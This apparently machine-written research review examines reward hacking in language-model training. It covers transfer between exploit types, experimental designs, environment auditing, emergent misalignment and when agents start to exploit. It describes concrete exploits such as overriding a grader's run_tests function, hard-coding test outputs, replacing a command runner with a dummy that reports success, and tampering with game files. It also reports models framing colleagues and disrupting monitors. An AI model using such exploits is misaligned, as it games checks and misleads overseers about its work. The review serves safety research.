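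EleutherAI's follow-up seems to show much more transfer, but its write-up is inconsistent about the training data. GPT-OSS 20B's exploit rate on ten test types rose from 0.03% at the first checkpoint to 61% at a late one. The write-up describes the training and test exploits as separate, but it also describes training on the 611 problems of the test split, and its epoch counts fit that split better than the 674-problem training split. If the model did train on the test types, this rise isn't evidence of transfer.

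### Why reinforcement learning was harder

EleutherAI had first tried to teach the exploits by reinforcement learning, mainly to Qwen 3 8B and 14B. It tried single attempts and repeated attempts with feedback, and varied the mix of exploit types and the training settings. The models learned to exploit very slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. EleutherAI considered such prompts too unlike real training. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure graders' rewards rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and much of that gap came from honest solutions with bugs.

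Reinforcement learning can only strengthen an exploit that the model tries, so it matters how often a model tries one. The model card *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* (2026) describes a later model that EleutherAI built by training Qwen3-8B on about 73,000 documents about exploits, including nearly 3,000 describing the ones in EleutherAI's own coding problems. When asked to exploit a flawed grader and given a description of it, the new model did so in 2.1% of attempts, compared with 0.9% for the original.

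If the exploit rate is 0.9%, a batch of eight attempts at one problem has about a 7% chance of containing an exploit, rising to about 16% if the rate is 2.1%. These rates are averages across exploit types, and both models' exploits were concentrated in the same three types, such as making any comparison come out as equal. The documents also described ways of reading answers that the grader had left in memory, but the model didn't learn them.

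When the new model was trained with reinforcement learning on problem sets rich in those three types, it learned to exploit almost every problem within tens of training steps. On sets where they were rare, exploitation did not rise sharply. This may explain much of the earlier difficulty, though EleutherAI also suspects that Qwen models are slow to transfer a tendency to exploit from one coding problem to another.

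Reinforcement learning can easily teach only the exploit types a model already uses, so the types left for testing tend to be harder for it. A low exploit rate on those types may then reflect a lack of ability rather than of transfer, so the investigator should calculate the transferred share only for types the model can carry out when asked.

### From a number puzzle to ordinary code

*Countdown-Code* uses a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returns both its solution and the file that tests the solution, so it can earn the reward by rewriting the test. The paper first trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which were exploits, and then used reinforcement learning with the flawed reward.

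The paper tested the models on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, where the exploit was to hard-code answers to the tests the model could see. Among solutions that passed those tests, the share that were exploits rose from 4% in the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 41% in the fully trained version, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The paper concludes that the models learned a disposition to exploit rather than a particular technique.

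The paper leaves solutions that fail the visible tests out of the exploit rate, so that a model doesn't look honest just because it fails at everything. But this means the rate can also rise because fewer honest solutions pass. Suppose a model produces 60 honest passes and 5 exploits, a rate of 8%. If training cuts the honest passes to 10, the rate becomes 33% with no additional exploits.

Another result makes this less likely to be the full explanation. When the researchers penalised exploits during reinforcement learning on the puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's exploit rate on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15% at the largest penalty. So about two-thirds of the increase in that rate seems to have depended on how much reward exploits earned during training.

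### Several exploits in one environment

An investigator should avoid testing a held-out exploit on tasks where a trained exploit also works, because the model can earn reward without trying anything else. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on the same number puzzle. The model could replace the test with a trivial one, remove the rule against reusing numbers or substitute an easier problem, each of which earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, it did these in 2.0%, 1.6% and 0.8% of attempts, respectively.

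The researchers used a method that confines what the model learns from detected exploits to a removable part of the network. During training, the share of attempts using the trivial test rose as high as 38%, while the other two exploits, which their detector couldn't identify, didn't emerge. When they penalised the trivial test instead in separate runs, the model stopped using it but removed the rule against reusing numbers in about 26% of attempts.

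So the lack of spread in the main runs doesn't show that the model could use only one exploit, since it had found one that worked. Ward and colleagues found that what the removable part had learned sometimes generalised to other types of exploit in other environments, which suggests that at least some of it wasn't specific to the puzzle.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* found similar flexibility in a model that was already using exploits. When the researchers blocked two of three families of exploit without telling the model, it switched to the third. Its answers to direct questions contained more reasoning about that family 12 to 17 training steps before it started using those exploits more often.

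Neither case is strictly transfer, because training was still rewarding the exploit that the model switched to. But both suggest another useful measurement. An investigator could start rewarding a held-out exploit in two models, only one of which has already learned other exploits, and count the training steps each takes to learn it. If the experienced model is faster on types of exploit it had never used, it must have learned something that the old and new types have in common.

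### Transfer outside coding

Coding exploits have much in common, so it is more notable when training on them leads a model to exploit other kinds of task. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to exploit in one area and tested them in others. Training on coding exploits alone raised the rate of sycophancy (here, giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of coding exploits from 4.2% to 28.3%.

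A model trained on sycophancy, coding exploits and overlong answers reached 68.9% for sycophancy and 59.7% for coding exploits. Using those figures as the trained rates, the transferred share is about 69% from coding to sycophancy and 43% from sycophancy to coding.

These are large effects, but the training was unusual. The models earned reward for scoring well and for evading a detector of exploits, so they may have learned a more general evasiveness than ordinary training would teach. Beigi and colleagues also compare the trained models with the original model, not with one trained as much on sound tasks. The GPT-3.5 experiments showed that this kind of comparison can exaggerate the effect of the exploits.

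*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) found more modest transfer with four "vulnerability games". In these games, a model could gain reward by behaving safely only when the situation looked like a test, copying text to raise an automatic score, overstating its confidence in its answers, or changing a score field it could access. Models often learned these exploits through reinforcement learning without being told to look for them. The exploits sometimes transferred to new tasks, but the paper calls this transfer "structured but limited". That sounds more like the patchy matrix above than a fully general habit.

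Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues also found uneven transfer. They built eight sets of multiple-choice questions, trained on four and tested on the others. In each of 15 rounds, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote five answers to each question, and the researchers trained it on the one that scored best. Its exploit rate on the four held-out sets rose to 2.6 times its starting level on average, but the rise was 1 percentage point on a set about managing emails and 19 points on one about selecting code. The model also reasoned more often about its evaluation and about what the user believed, which could explain why an exploit learned on one set helps with another.

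### What imitation can tell us about reasoning agents

EleutherAI's experiment, the clearest comparison of held-out types, trained models to imitate examples of exploits. So did *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which used conversations where an assistant exploits harmless tasks, many of them unrelated to computers. The models then exploited tasks they hadn't seen, including more realistic ones. As *Countdown-Code* points out, researchers had deliberately collected most of those demonstrations. Companies train reasoning agents very differently, and there are several reasons why the results may not carry over.

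Unlike reinforcement learning, imitation can teach a model an exploit that it would never have tried. Reinforcement learning also rewards honest successes in the same run, whereas a set of examples may contain only exploits. A model that imitates such a set could reasonably infer that it should act as an assistant that cheats. The cheating would then transfer widely to other types of exploit, even if occasional rewards for exploits during reinforcement learning wouldn't have that effect.

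In the number-puzzle experiments, Qwen3-8B's exploit rate on HumanEval was 3% after imitation but 17% after reinforcement learning, so an experiment that stopped after imitation would have shown almost no transfer. The ICML paper reports that in several cases exploits also persisted longer when a model had learned them by reinforcement learning than when it had copied them from another model.

In the GPT-3.5 experiments, results on the code-selection questions differed between two training methods. Exploitation rose most on these questions when the researchers repeatedly trained the model on its own best-scoring answers. When they trained it to imitate synthetic exploits with written reasoning, these questions were the only set without positive transfer. Part of the difference may come from the different baselines used in the comparisons.

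The experiments that did use reinforcement learning have other limits. Most used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the tasks were short, so the models had little chance to fail at several honest approaches before trying an exploit. The general resourcefulness explanation is mainly about what agents do after such failures. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* used a much larger model and many real training environments, but the post is mainly about how exploits lead to other misconduct rather than whether one exploit type leads to another.

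A more informative experiment would use reinforcement learning on long tasks, with a model whose earlier training is public. The training environments would include only half of the exploit types, and a comparison model would train on the same tasks with sound graders.

### Where one exploit type ends and another begins

The result also depends on how the investigator divides exploits into types. If the types are too narrow, near-copies of the trained exploits end up in the test and look like transfer. EleutherAI's published list for its follow-up experiment has several such pairs:

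| Training exploit | Held-out exploit | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Put a secret token in a comment, which makes the grader skip the tests | Put a different secret string in a comment, which makes the grader skip the tests | Almost everything |
| Hard-code answers to test cases given in the question | Hard-code answers to a small, fixed set of tests | The code the model has to write |
| Read expected outputs from a file the grader left behind | Read expected outputs from a module the grader left in memory | Copying a leaked answer |
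| Replace the grader's comparison with one that always returns true | Supply a checking function that always returns true | Making the check meaningless |

A model that had only learned to put secret words in comments would pass the first of these tests. The last pair requires more adaptation, though the idea is still familiar. The earlier experiment used a different split that held out the fake comparison, but any random split of the same 26 exploits is likely to put some closely related types on opposite sides.

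The number-puzzle experiments have a subtler version of this problem, because overriding a test and hard-coding an answer can involve much the same line of code. Some of the o4-mini examples cheated by returning a hard-coded "True", and the model that judged the HumanEval solutions counted functions that simply return "True" or "False" as exploits. Some of the apparent transfer could therefore come from repeating that line in a different place.

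Types that are too broad have the opposite effect and make transfer look smaller. In the invented matrix, an investigator could reasonably group altering the tests and overriding the comparison into one type, tampering with the grader. The only held-out rates left would then be 8%, and the transferred share would be 5%. With three separate types, the average over all the held-out combinations is about 25%. One investigator would report almost no transfer and the other a fair amount, even though the model's behaviour is the same.

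Investigators can reduce this problem by defining the exploit types before training and holding out whole families of related exploits. They should also publish the full matrix so that readers can group the types differently. Better still, they could have people who haven't seen the results rate how similar each held-out exploit is to the trained ones, to estimate *S* in the earlier formula. If the transferred share falls to zero as similarity falls, the model has learned some exploits and their variants. If it levels off well above zero, even for exploits that can't have appeared in earlier training, the model has probably learned a general habit.

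## Changing the training environments and measuring what remains

The experiments with held-out exploit types don't show whether a model would have started exploiting tasks without training in flawed environments. The most direct way to find out is to train some copies of a model in sound environments and others in flawed ones, then compare their exploit rates on other tasks.

### Four copies of one agent

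Repairing the graders alone doesn't change whether the environments ever reward an agent for admitting failure. To vary both, an investigator needs four copies of a checkpoint from just before reasoning training, all trained on the same tasks for the same number of steps. Two copies have sound graders and two have graders with known flaws. In each pair, one copy is also rewarded for honestly reporting that it can't finish an impossible task.

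The investigator then tests the copies on held-out exploit types, using unfamiliar tasks where the honest path is hard. The table shows what each explanation predicts. The numbers are invented and assume an exploit rate of 5% before training. General resourcefulness has two columns because an agent could become persistent by succeeding at hard tasks or by never getting any reward when it stops.

| Training | Specific exploits from flawed environments | General habit from flawed environments | General habit from succeeding at hard tasks | General habit from never being rewarded for stopping |
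|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound graders, admissions rewarded | 5% | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Sound graders, admissions not rewarded | 5% | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| Flawed graders, admissions rewarded | 5% | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| Flawed graders, admissions not rewarded | 5% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Every explanation predicts that the two copies trained with the flawed graders will have high rates of the exploit types those graders rewarded. Those rates therefore show only whether the training worked.

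Real results would probably be a mixture. Suppose the four rates, in the table's order, were 8%, 14%, 20% and 40%. Flawed graders would then have raised the exploit rate by 12 points when the training rewarded admissions and by 26 points, more than twice as much, when it didn't. The rate for the copy with both repairs would still be 3 points above the starting rate, and persistence learned from honest success could explain only those 3 points.

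The reward for admitting failure could become a flaw if it teaches an agent to give up too early. The copies with flawed graders also get less practice at honest work, so they may exploit a new task because they are worse at doing it properly. The investigator should therefore measure honest ability too, and compare the copies on tasks that all four can do.

No published experiment seems to have trained all four copies of a reasoning agent and tested them on held-out exploits. Anthropic covered half of the design with two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one trained with environments that reward accepting failure and one without. A few experiments on smaller or open models cover the other half.

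### One loophole, open and closed

*Steering RL Training* has the clearest comparison of a sound and a flawed grader. It trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems, with a prompt that mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution. In the flawed version, the model could replace the grader's function by defining its own with the same name, but the prompt didn't mention this.

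Before training, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of attempts. After 200 training steps, it exploited the loophole on 79% of the test problems, while copies trained with the loophole closed did so on about 0%. In another 14% of cases, the model solved the problem correctly but still replaced the grader's function.

The model initially tried the exploit in 0.09% of attempts. With 256 attempts per training step, the first 80 steps would include about 18 tries at that rate. That was evidently enough, because the model learned the exploit within 80 to 100 steps in every run.

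The flaw clearly caused this exploit, and training on the same hard problems without the flaw did not produce it. But the experiment is a weak test of general resourcefulness. The researchers turned off the model's reasoning mode and limited each answer to 1,536 tokens, so the training gave it little chance to learn persistence. The test problems also had the same loophole with the function renamed, so the results don't show what either copy would do on a different kind of task.

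The researchers then left the loophole open and tried to stop training from rewarding its use. Penalising exploits flagged by a perfect detector kept the exploit rate at about 0%, while leaving them out of the training updates let it rise to 0.9%. The detector didn't flag correct solutions that also replaced the grader's function, so training could keep reinforcing the replacement. Rewarding only correct answers can therefore still reinforce part of an exploit.

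Another problem with imperfect detectors is that exploiting can still earn more than failing honestly when the model can't solve a problem. An answer in the right format earned 0.5, passing the tests earned another 3, and the penalty for a detected exploit was 3. If the detector catches 90% of exploits, an exploit earns 0.5 nine times out of ten and 3.5 otherwise, an average of 0.8. An honest failure earns only 0.5. One of the runs with a 90% accurate detector did end with a high exploit rate.

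In general, if the detector catches a share *q* of exploits and the penalty is *P*, an exploit earns 3.5 − *qP* on average. This is below 0.5 only if *P* is greater than 3/*q*, which is about 3.3 for a 90% detector and 4.3 for a 70% one. Larger penalties also take more reward away from honest solutions that the detector flags by mistake.

### When every rewarded answer is honest

*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* removed exploits from the training data, and the exploit rate still rose. It used coding problems that came with test cases, one of which was wrong. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and it did so in 28% of its answers. They sampled ten answers to each problem, kept only honest ones and checked these by hand and with a model, which left 146 examples.

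They then trained GPT-4o-mini to imitate the examples, including the reasoning, but without the instruction to pass the tests. On new problems from the same collection, the model exploited significantly more often than before. When they kept the instruction in the training prompt, the same training made the model exploit less.

The researchers call this change of prompt *re-contextualization*. It works because the model's reasoning often leaned towards exploits even when its answers were honest. The model mentioned the tests in 50% of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32% and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In one trace, it considered adding a workaround for the wrong tests, then decided to write the correct logic first. Training reinforces everything in an example, so the model apparently learned to think about passing the tests without being told to. On new problems,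 that reasoning sometimes led to an exploit.

The effect depends on how often a model exploits before this training. The same 146 examples raised the exploit rate of GPT-4o but lowered the rates of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started high. For those two, the many honest answers presumably mattered more than the reasoning. But every model exploited more after re-contextualized training than after training with the original prompt.

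The result's major limitation is that the reasoning came from a prompt that encouraged exploits, whereas ordinary reasoning training uses the same prompt to generate an attempt and to learn from it. The researchers say this re-contextualization is almost certainly not why frontier models exploit their tasks. They also didn't train a model on the answers without the reasoning, which would have tested the proposed mechanism directly. The experiment shows that perfect labels don't guarantee an honest model, but it doesn't show that they fail in normal training.

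Still, ordinary training might produce similar reasoning without any special prompt. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* points out that developers look for tasks a model usually fails, because the model learns most from them. It also cites Anthropic research in which repeated test failures activated a pattern inside the model that resembled desperation and was linked to exploits. If an agent finds an honest solution after many failures, training would reward the whole attempt, perhaps including whatever was pushing the agent towards an exploit. The post offers this as a guess, but if it is right, even perfectly sound environments could make agents exploit more.

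The two copies with sound graders would be a good place to look for this effect. The investigator could measure how often rewarded attempts include reasoning about an exploit, and check whether that rate rises before the rate of exploits on the held-out tasks does.

Developers could also generate answers with a prompt that forbids exploits, then train the model on those answers with a prompt that allows them. The model might then learn to work honestly even when it has permission to cheat.

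### Rewarded exploits and wider misconduct

A 2025 experiment at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues also suggests that a prompt can change what a model learns from the same reward. They gave a model knowledge of exploits and trained it in vulnerable coding environments. The model then misbehaved in ways unrelated to passing tests, such as sabotaging work, cooperating with malicious actors and pretending to be better aligned than it was. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct *emergent misalignment*.

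Three changes each reduced the wider misconduct: preventing the exploits, making safety training more varied, and using *inoculation prompting*, which presents exploits as acceptable during training. One such prompt, from *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), tells the model that exploiting the environment is helpful because the developers want to find its weaknesses. The paper also includes a prompt meant to have the opposite effect, which warns that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use such exploits.

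With inoculation prompting, exploits can still earn rewards. If the method reduces misconduct elsewhere, what a model learns from a reward must depend partly on how the prompt describes the rewarded act. An investigator should therefore use the same prompts for all four copies, and shouldn't assume that the results would hold with other prompts.

Later experiments found less misconduct beyond the exploits themselves. Golechha and colleagues followed Anthropic's method with open models and programming-contest problems. They trained comparison models in the same way but with the exploits disabled, so their study also compares sound and flawed environments. However, the study measured this wider misconduct, not whether the models exploited new tasks.

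Most of the increase came from two tests, one of whether the model would frame a colleague and one of whether it would disrupt a monitoring system. These are the results for the models that learned about the exploits from documents and then learned to use them:

| Model | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Questions about alignment | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, run 1 | 65% | 4% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
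| OLMo 7B, run 2 | 39% | 10% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| OLMo 32B, run 1 | 25% | 9% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| OLMo 32B, run 2 | 15% | 15% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

Two runs of the same training can evidently differ a lot, so comparing copies with one run each could easily mislead. The published overall scores also look too low. The first run's 12.8% equals the sum of its four rates divided by six, which counts two discarded tests as zeros. The average of the four tests is 19.3%.

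The comparison models showed that the rewarded exploits did not cause all of the misconduct, which a before-and-after comparison would have missed. In two of the four models, the documents alone increased misconduct before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen. OLMo 7B also drifted slightly towards misconduct when it trained with the exploits disabled. Golechha and colleagues also tried inoculation prompts, but the effect was less clear than in Anthropic's experiment.

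In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a more varied set of flawed coding environments, without telling the models about the exploits beforehand. After training, both models exploited unfamiliar environments more often, including Palisade's chess game, but showed almost no wider misconduct on the same kinds of test.

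Their results are more informative about exploits than about misconduct. In new environments, the trained models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped. In a maze task, the reward function was easy to game and the models could have found it by searching the files, but they rarely looked. Yudelson and Ivanov concluded that the models had learned a set of transferable exploits and a slight preference for using them, not a general drive to seek reward.

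This falls somewhere between the first two columns of predictions. Some of the exploits were also fairly inventive. The tests in one training environment varied so much that the researchers expected no single exploit to work on all of them, but GPT-OSS found one. It replaced the program that ran the commands with a dummy that always reported success.

Yudelson and Ivanov compared the trained models with the original ones, not with copies trained in sound environments. Their results therefore can't show how much of the increase came from flaws in the environments and how much from reinforcement learning on coding tasks in general. Adding those copies would complete half of the four-copy design, on models that already reason and use tools.

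It isn't clear why Anthropic found so much more of the wider misconduct. Documents or hints about exploits may lead a model to see all exploits as one kind of bad behaviour. But Anthropic and Golechha et al. both saw some misconduct when they supplied knowledge of the exploits through prompts alone. The choice of model may matter too, although GPT-OSS and Kimi did become broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them to imitate bad examples. According to a commenter on their post, several other groups tried to produce wider misconduct this way, failed and never published. If so, the published experiments overstate how reliably it happens.

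### Why a sound environment is hard to certify

All of these comparisons assume that the environments believed to be sound really are, but even careful developers get this wrong. Expert mathematicians reviewed the very difficult maths problems in the FrontierMath benchmark before it was used. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* reports that the benchmark's developer, Epoch AI, later found errors in about a third of the official solutions.

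SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to fix a flawed benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and that the company selected 500 of them. It later audited 138 problems from this set that o3 didn't consistently solve. In 18.8% of the audited problems, or about 26, the tests checked for features that the problem description didn't mention. We can't apply this rate to the whole benchmark because OpenAI chose problems that o3 struggled with. If none of the other 362 problems had this flaw, it would affect about 5% of the 500.

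OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

A wrong answer key would be harmful in training even though it isn't an exploit, because honest attempts would score zero and only attempts that got around the grader could score higher.

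Training also exposes flaws that earlier checks miss. *Avalon-M1* (2026) audited its environments before training, but still merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments during the run. Not all of the fixes were for exploits. Some public environments leaked answers, for example by including the names of hidden tests in the feedback. Others were broken, including one that lacked the reference programs needed for 982 of its tasks.

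Removing one source of leaked answers often leaves others. After models copied fixes from the Git history, *Maco-RL* removed that history. It also had to remove build files, installed copies of the same software and duplicate source folders, all of which could contain the answer.

Another approach is to have an agent search for exploits before training begins. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes repairing the environments and running a "hack agent" on them repeatedly until it found no successful exploit in any of them. This is a sensible check, but it covers only what that agent can find in the number of attempts it gets. If 100 independent attempts at a task find no exploit, the true exploit rate could still be as high as about 3% (the 95% upper bound). At that rate, a group of 16 training attempts would have a 39% chance of including at least one exploit. The model in training may also become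 better at finding exploits than the agent that checked the environment.

An investigator can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting known flaws in different proportions of the training tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* provides a way to add exploits to existing environments so that a program can detect with certainty when an agent uses them. If the investigator planted flaws in 0%, 2%, 4% and 8% of the training tasks, and the exploit rates on held-out types were 11%, 15%, 19% and 27%, each percentage point of flawed tasks would add 2 percentage points to the exploit rate.

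If the rate before training was 5%, the copy with no planted flaws is still 6 points higher. Hidden flaws in 3% of the tasks would explain this if they have the same effect as the planted ones. The investigator can attribute the rise to general resourcefulness only if an audit shows that the real share of hidden flaws is well below 3%. The environment can be imperfect as long as the investigator has a good estimate of how flawed it is.

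### Low exploit rates in late 2026

Developers have been repairing their training environments, so the behaviour of their newest models might seem to be the result of a very large experiment. On Gray Swan's tracker, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 0.8% and 1.1% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported a rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs. According to Faisal, the seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) and Gemini 4 Hydrogen (18.6%), also cheated much less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

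These figures compare different models, so they don't by themselves show a fall over time. They also may not be directly comparable with the results in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July.

In those tests, Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat in 7.8% of its 475 runs and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). But AISI counted attempts to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, such as searching the internet for a published solution, while Gray Swan uses ordinary tasks. In one of Gray Swan's tasks, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using.

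AISI's figures also show no steady improvement between OpenAI's releases. The rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and with 475 runs each, these differences could easily be due to chance. To measure a fall in the rate, someone would have to run each developer's older and newer models on the same tasks.

A real fall since the summer is plausible, but it wouldn't show which change was responsible, because developers have changed several things at once. Anthropic said in September that it was renewing its efforts to fix or remove bad environments and expanding its alignment training. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a commentary from the same month, adds that the company had paused its riskiest reinforcement learning. The MiMo developers also repaired their environments and added alignment examples to the training data.

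The repairs could have reduced exploits learned from flawed environments, and the alignment training could have reduced exploits that came from general resourcefulness. If a fall in exploits had a 90% chance of happening under the first explanation and a 70% chance under the second, observing it would give a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 in favour of learned exploits.

Exploit rates can fall without any change in training. In *Every Model Cheats*, stricter instructions cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although they made four models cheat more. The remaining exploits shifted from searching the web towards probing the test infrastructure. A model could also cheat less during a test because it recognises that the test is looking for cheating.

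A developer that has both repaired its training environments and added new alignment training could separate the effects by training four copies of a checkpoint from before the changes. One copy would get only the repaired environments, one only the new alignment training, one both and one neither. The developer would then test all four on types of exploit that neither change had targeted. If the repairs alone produced most of the drop in exploitation, this would be strong evidence that flawed environments had taught the behaviour. If the alignment training alone did so, the origin would remain uncertain, because extra training can suppress a habit wherever it came from.

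## Observing when the agent exploits and what it gives up

Anyone who can run an agent can record when it first uses an exploit, then change the task to see what it will give up to avoid one. Training four copies of the agent, by contrast, is expensive and requires access to the model's parameters.

According to the table of predictions, a resourceful agent should turn to exploits after honest attempts fail, and use them less when a legitimate alternative is easy. An agent repeating a fixed habit should exploit early, no matter how easy the alternative is.

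### When exploits begin

Most recorded exploits begin late in the attempt. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gave each of 17 models one attempt at each of 38 tasks and found exploits in 105 attempts. It looked for the first visible sign of an exploit in 57 of these and identified it in 51. The median sign came 71% of the way through the attempt, and 30 of the 51 came in the final third, compared with the roughly 17 expected if exploits began at random points. *BenchShield* (2026), a paper on protecting the scoring of agent benchmarks, found exploits in 314 of 456 attempts. The median first try at an exploit came 60% of the way through and the median first success 76%, although agents began exploring the environment for openings much earlier.

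These percentages make exploits look later than they are, because a successful exploit often ends the attempt. If an agent exploits at step 20 and submits at step 25, the exploit came 80% of the way through. If the agent had instead kept working honestly until step 200, step 20 would have been only 10% of the way through. Some exploits also can't happen early, such as inventing the result of an experiment that the agent was supposed to run.

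A better measure is the chance that an agent starts exploiting at its next step, given that it hasn't done so yet. The investigator can compare this chance after a failed honest attempt with the chance after other steps at the same stage. If it is 6% after a failed test and 1% after a passed one, failure seems to make exploiting more likely. If it is 3% after both, exploits may simply become more likely as time passes.

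Even when exploits are clearly linked to failure, the link doesn't show what taught the agent to exploit. In *Coding or Cheating?*, agents typically began with honest work and searched the project's history for the official fix once they got stuck. When they found nothing, they searched Git's internal storage and then the rest of the computer. This looks like resourcefulness, but the paper attributes it to a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked answers. Models from different companies used similar sequences of commands, which supports this explanation, though they could also have learned these from ordinary text about Git. The paper analyses the agents' behaviour and not their training, so its explanation remains a hypothesis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's special-casing, which also tended to follow honest failures, is a firmer example of a learned exploit because Anthropic traced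 it to training.

An early exploit can be more informative than a late one. If an agent immediately exploits a task it could easily have done honestly, we can explain that by habit but not by a search for a workable option.

### Putting a price on the alternative

In Palisade's chess experiment, the agents had almost no chance of winning without cheating. *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models* describes a two-week project at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, in which Kroiz, Singh and colleagues adapted the experiment. They gave agents a legitimate alternative to cheating and could adjust how much the agents had to give up to use it.

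The agent plays against a program, either at chess or at tic-tac-toe on a 6×6 board, where four in a row wins. It has a command line, so it can also win by tampering with the game's files. A win adds 10 points, a draw or a loss subtracts 1, and the agent's instructions are to get the highest score possible. The agent can request hints, each of which reveals an optimal move but subtracts a set number of points. Winning with one hint scores 3 if the deduction is 7 points, and −1 if it is 11, the same as losing without a hint.

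The researchers wanted to measure the models' inclinations, so they tried to equalise what the models knew. They told every agent to learn the game by reading its code, which gave each one a chance to notice the loopholes. In tic-tac-toe, the agent also played and lost a practice game, so it knew the opponent was strong.

An attempt counts as a hint run if the agent asks for a hint before trying to cheat, and as an exploit run if it tries to cheat first. The researchers then calculate:

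hint-hack ratio = hint runs / (hint runs + exploit runs)

The researchers made 20 attempts at each hint penalty with GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro. They measured hint runs as a share of all runs that used either a hint or an exploit, so 9 hint runs, 6 exploit runs and 5 with neither give 9/15, or 60%. In both games, this ratio fell roughly in a straight line as the penalty rose, and at 11 points the models almost never took the hint. GPT-5 was the most likely to choose hints over exploits and Gemini 3 Pro the least likely. With 20 attempts, the margin of error around a ratio of 50% is about ±22 percentage points, so the steady trend is better evidence than any single ratio.

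The researchers conclude that these models weigh costs and benefits, and cheat more as the alternative becomes too expensive. However, the ratio can fall even if cheating doesn't increase. If the hint runs in the example fell from 9 to 2 and the exploit runs stayed at 6, the ratio would drop from 60% to 25%. Investigators should therefore also report the exploit rate at each price.

The researchers also tested o3-mini and two sizes of GPT-OSS at a price of 11. These models still often bought hints, even though a hint could no longer improve their score. They may not have understood the scoring, or may not have been trying to maximise their score. Ignoring the price isn't by itself a sign of a learned exploit, since these models used the legitimate option regardless of price.

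According to the researchers, the first player can always win this version of tic-tac-toe. The opponent moved first and played optimally, so even perfect hints couldn't have produced a win. The agents never discovered this because each attempt ended at the first hint. The results therefore reflect how useful the agents expected a hint to be. A model that expected the hints to be unhelpful would have had a reason to avoid them, however little it had to give up to use one.

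### The price at which an agent switches

If the models were only maximizing points, they should have exploited no matter how many points a hint deducted, since a successful exploit scores 10 and a hint always lowers the score. The researchers suggest that the models may be weighing points against something else, such as a bias against cheating.

The hint penalty at which an agent switches to exploits gives a rough measure of that bias. Suppose the agent expects to win with either one hint or an exploit, a hint deducts *p* points, and the agent treats cheating as if it deducted *k* points. The agent then compares 10 − *p* with 10 − *k* and exploits when *p* is greater than *k*. If *k* varied evenly between 0 and 10 from one attempt to the next, the hint-hack ratio would fall in a straight line as *p* rose, much as it did in the experiment.

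This difference between models is hard to see when the task offers no legitimate alternative. When the researchers removed the hints from tic-tac-toe, each model exploited either almost never or almost always.

An investigator could estimate *k* before and after reasoning training. If training only made the agent better at finding loopholes, *k* might stay the same. A fall in *k* would suggest that the agent had become more willing to use the loopholes it already knew about.

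### Experiencing failure and being told about it

Kroiz and colleagues also varied whether o3 and GPT-5 won or lost the practice game by giving them a weak or a strong opponent. The official game always had the strong opponent. After losing the practice game, both models exploited more often and bought more hints.

The rise in hint use is good evidence that these agents were searching for anything that would work. A habit of exploiting when work gets hard could explain the extra exploits, but not why they also used the legitimate option more.

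The result mostly disappeared for o3 and weakened for GPT-5 when the researchers merely told the models that they had won or lost a practice game. An investigator who described a task as difficult in the prompt could therefore wrongly conclude that difficulty has little effect.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* found a similar contrast between real difficulty and pressure in the prompt. Its testbed, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, adds detectable loopholes to text-based games. The researchers made Wordle harder by cutting guesses from six to two, and two other puzzles harder by adding discs or shuffling more tiles. Exploit rates rose with difficulty for most of the five models, as they had with Thaman's harder task variants. But telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference, and the Claude and Gemini models exploited less under this kind of pressure.

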